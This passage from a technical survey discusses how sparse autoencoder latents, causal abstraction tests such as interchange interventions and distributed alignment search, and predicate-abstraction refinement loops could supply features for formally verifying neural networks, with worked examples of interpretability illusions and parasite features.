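The theorem may still point to useful changes in training. Nelson and colleagues tried three, adding them one at a time: allowing latents to be negative, penalising directions that are far from perpendicular, and replacing the encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. After latents are matched between the two runs, the overlap in the table is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

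| Autoencoder on Pythia-160M | Average squared error | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| With penalty on directions | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two runs share roughly 23 of the 40 active latents, and 0.631 means about 31. The five-step encoder had the smallest residual but also the lowest overlap. On synthetic data made from random directions, the same design had almost no error and an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that separate training runs on real activations get stuck in different solutions.

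Labels could be inaccurate even if two training runs learned identical features. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so both runs could learn the same "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

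## Does the network compute with the feature?

A latent can fire exactly when its concept is present and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has the activation h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), where h₃ is 1 if the image contains a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The predicate h₃ > 0.5 detects pedestrians perfectly, but y doesn't depend on h₃.

This predicate sorts the activations into two groups but doesn't help prove anything about y. If the verifier has only the bounds 0 and 1 for h₁ and h₂, it can conclude only that y is between −1 and 1 in either group. The predicate would help only if the verifier also had a relation between it and the coordinates the network uses, such as "h₁ is below 0.2 whenever h₃ is 1". The verifier would have to prove that relation from the earlier layers, and it could then just as well track h₁ < 0.2 directly.

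A theorem can mention a feature even if the network does not compute with it. For example, "Whenever the pedestrian latent exceeds 2, the output is not 'accelerate'" may be true because other parts of the activation carry the same information. The latent then appears in the theorem's statement, but the proof has to rely on other predicates.

### Latents for the variables of a grammar

It is hard to say which variables a model ought to use for ordinary text. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One of these languages, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. To complete an expression correctly, a writer has to count how many parts are still missing. The count starts at 1, each digit lowers it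 by 1, and an operator with n operands raises it by n − 1. For example, the count is 1 after a two-operand operator followed by one digit.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first of the model's two blocks and found a latent that is active exactly when the count is 1. They then held this latent at its largest absolute value, at the negative of that value, or at zero, and let the model complete unfinished expressions. If the latent controlled the count, at least one of these settings should have changed how much the model wrote. In the four published examples, the expressions lacked 4, 1, 2 and 8 parts, and the model supplied exactly that many under every setting. A latent for adjectives in a language modelled on English also had practically no effect on the output.

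More than 99% of the model's own expressions are valid, so it must keep track of the count. It may use other latents or recompute the count in the second block. The experiment therefore shows that this one latent doesn't control the count, but leaves open whether a combination of latents would. Menon and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards latents for having an effect. It often produced latents that changed the output, but they present this as a proof of concept.

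### Causal abstraction

Holding a latent at a fixed value shows whether it has any effect. Causal abstraction also requires the effect to be the one that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a fixed function. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its function would give, and later variables are computed as usual.

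Beckers and Halpern worked out the general theory in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Let α be a map from the states of a network N to the states of an algorithm A, and ω a map from interventions on N to interventions on A. Then A is an abstraction of N if α reaches every state of A, ω reaches every permitted intervention on A, and every intervention I in its domain satisfies

α(state of N under I) = state of A under ω(I).

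In a constructive abstraction, the value of each variable in the algorithm depends only on that variable's own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the groups, together with the maps from each group to its variable's value, an alignment.

Geiger and others applied the theory to trained networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then copies the part of the source's activation that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables into the base run and runs the later layers. The researcher also swaps that variable's value in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm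 then give the same output.

Groups of whole neurons are too rigid if a network represents a variable as a direction. Distributed alignment search, a later method by Geiger and others, looks for the right directions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes it as learning an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular directions of length 1. If these are the rows of a matrix Q, the activation after the swap is

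h′ = h_base + QᵀPQ(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts Q until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. If the variable has a single coordinate, with direction q, then q · h > τ is a half-space predicate like those from probes and latents.

### Adding three numbers

Consider a network that receives a, b and c and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. For the base (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's S with the source's should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

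The table shows the results of this test on three networks that all add correctly but have different hidden activations. The last column uses a second source, which also has S = 9.

| Hidden activation | Part swapped | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the hypothesis | S | 12 | 12 |
| (a + b, c) | first neuron | 12 | 12 |
| (a, b + c) | first neuron | 9 | 9 |
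| (a, b + c) | second neuron | 12 | 15 |
| (a, b, c) | direction (1, 1, 0) | 12 | 12 |

The second source shows that the second network's second neuron does not hold a + b. With only the first source, the network seems to pass, because swapping that neuron also gives 12 by coincidence. All three numbers are 3 higher in the source than in the base, so swapping any two of them raises the sum by 6.

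In the third network, no neuron holds a + b, but distributed alignment search could find the direction (1, 1, 0). Swapping the component along this direction gives the predicted output for every base and source. But the network never adds a and b before it adds c, and it would also pass the test for b + c or a + c. A perfect result can therefore fit more than one algorithm, as Méloux and others showed more generally in 2025. This isn't a problem for verification, because any of the three sums could be a useful predicate.

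### Compared with abstraction in formal methods

Formal verification also uses a map α from detailed states to abstract ones. Let f be a step of the program and f♯ the corresponding step of the abstract model. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) distinguishes two conditions:

- f♯ is a correct approximation if α(f(s)) ≤ f♯(α(s)) for every s;
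- f♯ is a complete approximation if the two sides are equal.

Here s is a set of program states, and "≤" means that the abstract step covers everything the program can do, and possibly more. Soundness requires only the first condition. Causal abstraction requires effects to match exactly in every state, which is more than a verifier needs.

The difference matters when the match is imperfect. An abstract model of the adding network might record only that S is between 8 and 10, which implies that y is between 11 and 13 when c = 3. This range is imprecise but includes every output the network can produce in that case. An algorithm that predicts y = 12 and is right for 95% of pairs excludes outputs that the network produces for the other 5%.

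Interchange accuracy is usually measured on a sample, but a sound abstraction must cover every permitted input. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and others prove that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the training loss for swaps is zero on every pair of base and source inputs. Checking every pair is rarely possible. For example, the Max-of-K models of Gross and colleagues have 16.8 million inputs, or about 2.8 × 10^14 pairs. For very small networks, a written proof can replace the check, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* contains one for an addition network.

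Swaps can also produce activations that no input reaches. Grant and others prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from u and the second from v gives a point outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². For example, if r = 1, then u = (0.9, 0.1) and v = (0.1, 0.9) are inside the disc, but their mixture (0.9, 0.9) is outside it. A sound abstraction may also contain unreachable activations. They can only cause false alarms there, but in an interchange test they can also cause false successes, because the network may behave on them in ways it never does on real inputs.

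The two kinds of abstraction can be combined, at least outside neural networks. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) builds over-approximations of a causal transition system and refines them with counterexamples. The method also needs a map from interventions on the original system to interventions on the abstract one.

### From an interchange result to a sound one

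A verifier could use the hypothesis about S if it had a bound that holds for all swaps. To get one, someone first fixes the direction that is supposed to hold S. The verifier then proves that, for every permitted base and source, the network's output after the swap differs from the algorithm's by at most δ. With this bound, the abstract model returns the interval from S + c − δ to S + c + δ instead of a single number.

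This interval always contains the network's ordinary output, because the permitted pairs include those with the same source and base, and swapping within such a pair changes nothing. Suppose an imperfect adding network has a proved δ of 0.1. If S is at most 9 and c is at most 3, the output is at most 12.1, which proves that it stays below 12.5. For a predicate about the activation, the verifier would also need a bound on the difference between S and the value read from the activation.

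Only the pairs with identical base and source matter for soundness. The other pairs provide evidence that the output depends on S as predicted, and so that a predicate about S is likely to be useful. A verifier could find δ by adapting the paired encoding that Hadad and colleagues used for certified patching, but only for networks about as small as theirs.

### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search can find a direction that passes the test even though the network does not use the feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if a feature is present and −1 if it is absent, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every input, and the output equals its value. With base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0), swapping either neuron alone leaves the output at 0. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the activation to (0, 1), and the output becomes 1. This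 swap lets the difference in the first neuron change the second, and therefore the output, although nothing connects the two neurons when the network runs normally.

Makelov and others call this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It arises when the swapped direction combines a "causally disconnected" direction, which correlates with the feature, and a "dormant" direction, which affects the output but hardly varies on real data. They argue that swapping several directions at once can produce the same illusion.

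*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. It attributes the illusions that Makelov and others found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions. A direction can still represent a feature when later layers ignore one of its components. If the example is changed so that both neurons always carry the feature, the network represents it along the diagonal, even though the later layers read only the second neuron.

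A verifier could tell the two cases apart if the network were small enough. In the original example, it could prove that the second neuron is 0 for every input, so the activation (0, 1) never occurs and the diagonal predicate is useless. In the altered example, the predicate h₁ + h₂ > 0 determines the sign of the output.

Language models are too large for this, so researchers need other ways to recognise misleading swaps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases where the harmful interventions are known, and scores detectors against them. It also notes that autoencoder reconstructions, like swaps, often depart from natural activations, and that the remedy Grant and others proposed reduces these departures overall without targeting the harmful ones.

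### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the variables to be directions. A researcher may first re-encode the activation with any invertible function, called an alignment map, and swap coordinates of the result. Distributed alignment search restricts the map to rotations and reflections. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

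- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activation and compute any variable from that input. The third ensures that, after a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the map performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

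The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. The experiments show that it often can be. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable records the order in which the two names recur. With maps built from reversible neural networks, interchange accuracy was near-perfect on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's progress on the task much more closely.

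Linear maps may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, and several studies have found such variables. More flexible maps can find them, but can also find variables that aren't there, and no principle determines how much flexibility to allow. Testing on new kinds of input offers some protection. The learned maps failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the training sentences.

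Linear maps are more practical for abstraction predicates anyway, because a direction adds one linear inequality to a verification query, whereas a variable defined by an eight-layer map would add a second network.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a thought experiment about an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. A direction in its activation controls the choice. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the "is or are" direction. Swapping activations along this combined direction makes the subject's gender determine the verb, as if the model had learned to write "the man is" and "the woman are".

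Unlike the subspace illusion, this needs no dormant direction, because the model uses the second direction all the time for its proper purpose. The first direction may also be a real feature that other tasks depend on. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature and prove when an invertible linear map can create one. Let the two classes of input (male and female subjects, say) lie at least d₁ on either side of zero along the first direction, with a spread of at most w within each class. Along the second direction, let values above d₂ give one output and values below −d₂ the other, let m be the largest absolute value that occurs, and let e be the smallest distance of any activation from these thresholds. A suitable map exists if the two directions are not parallel and

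e / w > (m + d₂) / (2d₁).

To change the output, a swap may have to move the activation by m + d₂ along the second direction. The classes are at least 2d₁ apart along the first direction, so the map has to multiply that distance by (m + d₂)/(2d₁). It scales differences within a class, which are at most w, by the same factor, and the results must stay below e so that swaps within a class don't change the output. With d₁ = 5, d₂ = 1, m = 3 and w = 2, the factor is 0.4, so e has to exceed 0.8. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter assumptions.

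This can mislead researchers about plausible algorithms as well as absurd ones. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does the same, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had proposed this carry variable but could not locate it with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, and the swaps worked.

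They doubt that the model uses this feature. The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer. Removing both reduced addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%, so the two directions may have a small effect, and models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The strongest evidence is that the carry could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require.

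A predicate is useful in a proof if the earlier layers determine its truth value and the later layers respond to the same quantity. In a parasite feature, the earlier layers determine one direction and the later layers respond to another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that a sparse autoencoder could merge two such directions into a single latent, but they did not test this.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

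The carry variable comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for methods of this kind. *MIB* tests language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the part about causal variables, each method turns an activation into features and selects those that should represent a given variable. The benchmark then swaps these features between the two prompts in each fixed pair and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

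Distributed alignment search did best. The latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. Like the comparisons with supervised probes, this one is somewhat uneven, because distributed alignment search trains on swaps like those in the test.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in a follow-up competition. These methods may have located variables that rotations miss, but some of their success may also come from the flexibility that let Sutter, Minder and colleagues align an algorithm with random networks. As one precaution, the benchmark's private test set for the task with names uses names and objects that are absent from the public data.

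### Certified swaps and fixed maps

Two papers from 2026 try to make interchange results more reliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual accuracy figure with a confidence bound. The bound applies to a distribution of inputs and swaps that the researcher specifies in advance. It remains valid even if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they seem good enough.

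In one experiment, the network classifies handwritten digits, and the simplified model keeps 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified model agreed with the network about 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that agreement was at least 90%. With a 50% chance of swapping, agreement fell to about 69%. An interchange accuracy therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how the swaps were chosen. Even 30,000 swaps with no disagreements would show only, with 95% confidence, that agreement is at least about 99.99%.

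The other paper, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026), avoids the problem of flexible maps by fixing the map in advance instead of learning it. It keeps some of a layer's neurons unchanged as the variables of the simplified model, and replaces each of the others with a constant or a linear function of those it keeps.

The paper also relates interchange accuracy to the difference between the two models' class scores. Let D be the average squared difference after a swap, taking the largest difference over the classes, and let M(t) be the probability that the network's winning class leads the runner-up by at most t. Then for every ε > 0,

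interchange accuracy ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε².

If the lead is always at least 1 and D is 0.01, accuracy is at least 96%. The bound is weak when many inputs lie close to a boundary between classes, since a tiny difference in scores can then change the answer.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee without probabilities. If the two models' scores never differ by more than ε and the lead always exceeds 2ε, the models give the same answer after every swap. A verifier would have to prove both conditions over a whole input region, which Asiaee does not attempt. The variables would also be single, unnamed neurons again.

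## How would a failed proof choose the next feature?

A verifier can handle only a few predicates, so it needs a rule for choosing the next one when a proof fails. Researchers at Saarland University have automated this choice for neural networks that select an agent's next action. Their predicates describe the agent's surroundings rather than the network's internals.

### Policy predicate abstraction

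A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for example which block to move next. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) try to prove that a policy computed by a neural network never leads from a permitted start state to an unsafe state. A state consists of integer variables, such as the position of a truck. Each action has a guard, which determines when it is possible, and an update, which changes the variables. The predicates are linear comparisons between variables or with constants, such as x ≤ y or x = 7.

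The verifier builds a graph of abstract states. It draws an edge from A to B if, in some state in A, the network picks an action whose guard holds there and whose update leads to a state in B. The graph covers every run the policy can produce, so if no path leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

The condition about the network takes the most computation to check, because the solver has to consider every ReLU. The general-purpose solver Z3 rarely finished. Marabou is much faster, but it works with real numbers instead of integers, so Vinzent and colleagues first let the variables take fractional values. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no edge. If it returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, they run it again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3, and continue until they find an integer solution or rule one out. Each query contains a single copy of the network. A rival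 method that analyses whole runs needs one copy per step, and outside the smallest task it got no further than seven steps in 12 hours.

People supplied the predicates in this study. When they supplied too few, each abstract state covered a large region of inputs and the queries about the network became slow, and when they supplied too many, the graph became too large.

### When the network picks a different action

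Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, start with no predicates and add them when a proof fails. When the graph contains a path to an unsafe state, they first check whether the path's sequence of actions is possible, ignoring the network. If it isn't, they add the failed condition's weakest preconditions at the earlier steps as predicates, much as a software verifier would.

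If the sequence is possible, the solver supplies one concrete run, and they evaluate the network on each state in it. If the network picks a different action from the one the path requires, the path is spurious because of the network's choice, even though the environment allows it.

Suppose a truck has a position from 0 to 5 and a load from 0 to 3, and position 5 is unsafe. The truck starts at position 4 with no load. The network drives on if the load is at least 2 and otherwise waits, and neither action changes the load. If the verifier tracks only whether the truck is at position 5, the graph has an edge from "not at 5" to "at 5". The solver's witness for this edge might be position 4 with a load of 3. But the truck starts with no load, so the network waits.

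Vinzent and colleagues compare the two states and add a predicate for each variable that differs, a method they call witness splitting. Here only the load differs, so the new predicate is "load < 3". A state with a load of 2 still satisfies it, so the next round finds that state as a witness and adds "load < 2". The network waits in every state that satisfies this predicate, which completes the proof.

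Every round separates at least two states that were in the same group. Since there are finitely many states, the loop always ends with a proof or a real violation, given enough time. Each run in the experiments had a 12-hour limit. The networks had two hidden layers, and the table shows some of the results for policies that ignore the cost of moves.

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Predicates | Rounds | Rounds due to the network's choice | Time |
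|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 9 seconds |
| 6 blocks | 16 | 40 | 23 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 64 | 32 | 7 | 8.1 hours |
| 8 blocks | 64 | 14 | 5 | 1 | no result |
| Sliding puzzle with 8 tiles | 64 | 128 | 66 | 12 | 11.7 hours |

Witness splitting settled 20 of 27 cases, proving 14 policies safe and finding violations in six. The established model checker nuXmv found some of the violations faster but proved no policy safe. Vinzent and colleagues put the current limit at around 80 predicates, with exceptions such as the sliding puzzle.

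### Does a cleverer choice help?

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable that differs, even one that had no influence on the network's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) try to leave out predicates for such variables. They let a set of variables move from their values in the witness towards those in the other state, and use Marabou to check whether the network's choice can change. If it can't, these variables get no new predicates.

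On one task with six blocks, this reduced the average number of predicates added because of the network's choices from 18 to 10. But the loop needed 30 rounds instead of 21, and the total stayed at 38 because other refinements added more predicates. No method was consistently fastest. On 9 of the 16 tasks that at least one method solved, choosing variables and thresholds at random took the same order of magnitude of time as the best method. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues suspect that the tasks are too small to reveal a difference.

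Finding a path to an unsafe state quickly made a larger difference. The search in the earlier study first explores abstract states where few predicates conflict with the unsafety condition. On one task with eight blocks, this cut the time from about 8 hours to under 3 minutes. These results give little reason to expect that better features alone would make proofs much faster. Features might still be useful where no named state variables exist, as with camera images.

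In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2022 study, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) note that predicates should ideally separate states in which the network behaves differently. If the boundary between two choices depends on many variables at once, comparisons such as "load < 2" can only approximate it. An internal feature, such as a direction in a hidden layer, might describe it better.

But such a predicate would make each query harder. Whether it holds after an action depends on the network's activation in the new state, so the solver would need a second copy of the layers that compute that activation. A predicate like "load < 2" adds only a linear inequality.

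Two later papers extend the method. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces the network with an ensemble of decision trees.

### A refinement loop for internal features

No published system appears to refine an abstraction with sparse autoencoder latents or concept probes. The following procedure combines parts that exist separately. It covers a single pass through a network whose early layers compute the activation h and whose later layers compute the output from h.

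1. The solver looks for an activation that is consistent with everything proved so far and makes the later layers violate the claim. If there is none, the claim is proved.
2. If it finds such an activation, h*, it checks whether a permitted input can produce the violation. If so, the claim is false.
3. If not, the violation is spurious. The verifier looks for a latent and a threshold that separate h* from the activations that permitted inputs produce.
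4. It adds this predicate and returns to step 1.

Step 2 can check whether any input produces a violating activation that gives every later ReLU the same sign as h* does. Checking only h* could miss a slightly different activation that is both reachable and in violation, while checking all violating activations at once is the original verification problem. With the ReLU signs fixed, the later layers are linear, so the violating activations form a convex polyhedron, and the query needs only the early layers and some linear inequalities. There may be exponentially many such polyhedra, so the procedure saves work only if a predicate that excludes one of them also excludes many others.

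For step 3, the verifier needs the lowest and highest score that permitted inputs can give each latent. One run of bound propagation gives bounds for all 16,384 latents of a typical dictionary. A latent can exclude h* if its score at h* lies outside these bounds. Running a few thousand permitted inputs through the network first would quickly eliminate most unsuitable latents, because two inputs rule out a latent if one gives it a score at or below its score at h* and the other gives it a score at or above. The verifier could then spend more time tightening the bounds for the rest.

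Setting the threshold at the edge of the proved range excludes as many activations as possible. The resulting predicate holds for every permitted input, so it doesn't increase the number of reachable abstract states.

### Interpolants and separating hyperplanes

Software verifiers often take new predicates from Craig interpolants. If two statements A and B contradict, an interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. In the lock program's false alarm, A is the statement that the program copied new into old and then added 1 to new, and B is the statement that the loop ended because new equals old. The inequality new ≠ old is an interpolant, and both its variables have names.

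In *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, McMillan (2020) compares the restriction on an interpolant's variables to the need to explain something in the listener's language. He adapts interpolants to statistical inference and learns them from data, so they explain a network's answers but don't prove that a property holds for all inputs.

For a network, A would be "a permitted input produces h" and B would be "h leads to a violation". They share only the coordinates of h, so an interpolant is a condition on unnamed neurons. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes logical explanations of this general kind. Its encoder turns a network, a sample input and the input's classification into a contradictory formula, from which an interpolation procedure can extract an explanation. The user can choose which of the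 unnamed internal neurons to consider.

A single half-space is sometimes enough to separate the reachable activations from the violating ones. If both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and they don't overlap, a hyperplane always runs between them without touching either. The small network with the output h₁ − h₂ meets these conditions. Its reachable activations form a triangle with corners at (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), and the violating ones are all points of the unit square with h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.1. The earlier predicate h₁ − h₂ > 0.1 separates the two sets, since it holds for every reachable activation and no violating one.

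Without a diagonal predicate, the verifier needs many thresholds on the two neurons. The 38 used earlier were more than necessary, since 15 equally spaced thresholds per neuron also work. They divide the square into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 cells, and h₁ − h₂ varies by less than 2/16 within each cell. No cell includes both a violating value (at most 0.1) and a reachable one (at least 0.2). The cells that come closest have ranges of 0.0625 to 0.1875 and 0.125 to 0.25. At the same resolution, a relation among ten neurons would require 16¹⁰ cells, or about a trillion.

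### How close must a named feature be?

A hyperplane separates the two sets, but it has no name, and the nearest named direction in a dictionary may not separate them. In the small network, a latent with the score h₁ − ch₂ separates the sets only if c is between 8/9 and 9/8, so its direction must be within 3.4 degrees of the ideal one, a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The gap between the sets is about 0.07 wide and 1.2 long, so a straight line through it can't tilt any further. The tolerance shrinks if the gap is narrower or the sets are larger.

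Several inaccurate features may succeed together. Suppose the dictionary contains two latents with the scores

a = h₁ − 0.8h₂,  b = h₁ − 1.25h₂ + 0.1.

Each direction is 6.3 degrees from the ideal one, almost twice the limit for a single predicate. Among permitted inputs, the lowest score is 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b. With no ReLUs in the later layers, there is only one violating region, so the compromise query in step 2 would settle this claim immediately. To show how features are chosen, suppose instead that the solver checks only the activation it has found.

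| Round | Violation found | Score a | Score b | Predicate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.22 | −0.30 | a > 0.19 |
| 2 | (1, 0.95) | 0.24 | −0.09 | b > 0.09 |
| 3 | none | | | |

In the first round, either latent could exclude the violation. The verifier picks a because the distance from the violation to the nearest permitted score, divided by the length of the latent's weight vector, is larger for a. In the second round, only b can exclude the violation. Any violating activation that satisfied both predicates would need h₂ to be above 0.45 and below 0.44, which is impossible, so the claim is proved.

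This approach fails if the reachable activations do not form a convex set, which is common in ReLU networks. In the earlier network with hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1, at least one of the two neurons is zero for every input, so the reachable activations lie on two line segments that form an L. Suppose the violation is at (0.4, 0.4). This point is inside the triangle spanned by the L, so every half-space that contains the whole L also contains the violation.

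Together, the predicates h₁ > 0.2 and h₂ > 0.2 can exclude it, because no permitted input makes both true. But each is true of some permitted inputs and false of others, so neither would stand out in a search for a single separating latent. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs, and each pair needs two thresholds.

### Coarse and fine dictionaries

A verifier might search more efficiently by starting with a small dictionary and moving to larger ones when a proof fails. It would try a general latent such as "starts with S" first, then more specific ones such as "short".

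If the verifier keeps the old predicates and adds new ones, each new abstract state lies inside an old one. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann use this to skip solver checks. If the coarse graph has no edge from state A to state B, no part of A can have an edge to any part of B in the finer graph. On one task with four blocks, this reduced the time from 84 minutes to 10, though the gain was usually small.

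The rule no longer applies if the verifier replaces the coarse dictionary with a finer one, because the new states may not lie inside the old ones. Earlier results about edges may then not carry over. Keeping both dictionaries avoids this but increases the number of predicates.

Because of absorption, the word "short" can activate its own latent and leave the more general "starts with S" latent at zero. The verifier therefore also can't assume that a specific latent fires only when its general counterpart does. If it ignored every state in which "short" is active and "starts with S" is not, it would miss a real input, and its proof would be unsound.

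Even without absorption, such containment does not hold in general, because one half-space lies entirely inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. If two latents have different directions, containment can hold only on a limited set of activations, such as the reachable ones. The verifier would have to prove it separately for each pair, and an absorbed word is a counterexample.

Matryoshka autoencoders are better suited to this use. Their nested dictionaries share latents, so with fixed thresholds, moving to a larger dictionary adds predicates without changing the old ones. They reduce absorption but don't eliminate it, so the verifier still can't assume containment.

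The links between general and specific latents could still guide the search. If "starts with S" almost excludes a violation, the verifier could first try the more specific latents linked to it. A wrong link would waste time but not affect soundness. Some features in a larger dictionary have no counterpart in a smaller one, so the search would also need a way to reach those.

### Progress and termination

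The guarantee for policies depends on a finite number of states. Activations are real numbers, so a loop could exclude one violation after another forever. Suppose the violating scores of a latent go up to 0.1 and the reachable ones start at 0.2. If the verifier always set the threshold just above the latest violation, it might try 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on without reaching 0.1.

Setting the threshold at the edge of the proved range prevents this. Each latent then needs at most one lower and one upper threshold, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents allows at most 32,768 rounds if the bounds stay fixed. But the loop may run out of useful latents before it finds a proof.

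A solver can sometimes detect in advance that a set of latents is insufficient by finding a permitted input and a violating activation that have the same score on every latent in the set. No combination of thresholds on these latents can separate such a pair, so the verifier has to add other latents or use unnamed predicates. Splitting on the signs of neurons, as existing verifiers do, guarantees that the loop ends, although there may be too many cases to check in practice.

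A verifier can add predicates about the true activation in any order, but undoing an abstraction of the network itself requires more care. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) shrink a network by merging neurons and replacing others with constants, then reverse some of these changes when they find a spurious counterexample. Reversing them in an arbitrary order can make the abstraction unsound, so they track the dependencies between changes in a graph. Their method was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than that of Elboher and colleagues.

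### The cost of unnamed predicates

A proof of a claim about inputs and outputs is just as valid if it uses the signs of 200 unnamed neurons, but it explains little about why the claim is true, even if it also uses a few named features.

A combination of named features may be easier to understand than a new direction. In the small network, the average of the scores a and b is h₁ − 1.025h₂ + 0.05. Its direction is within the tolerated range, so one threshold on the average settles the claim. A reader who understands both latents has some idea of what their average measures, but a sum of 50 latents would be hardly any clearer than an unnamed direction.

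The verifier can also simplify a proof after finding it, by removing unnecessary predicates one at a time, as Geng, Wang and colleagues did with the neurons in activation patterns. If it tried removing the unnamed predicates first, it would keep the named ones wherever either kind was sufficient.
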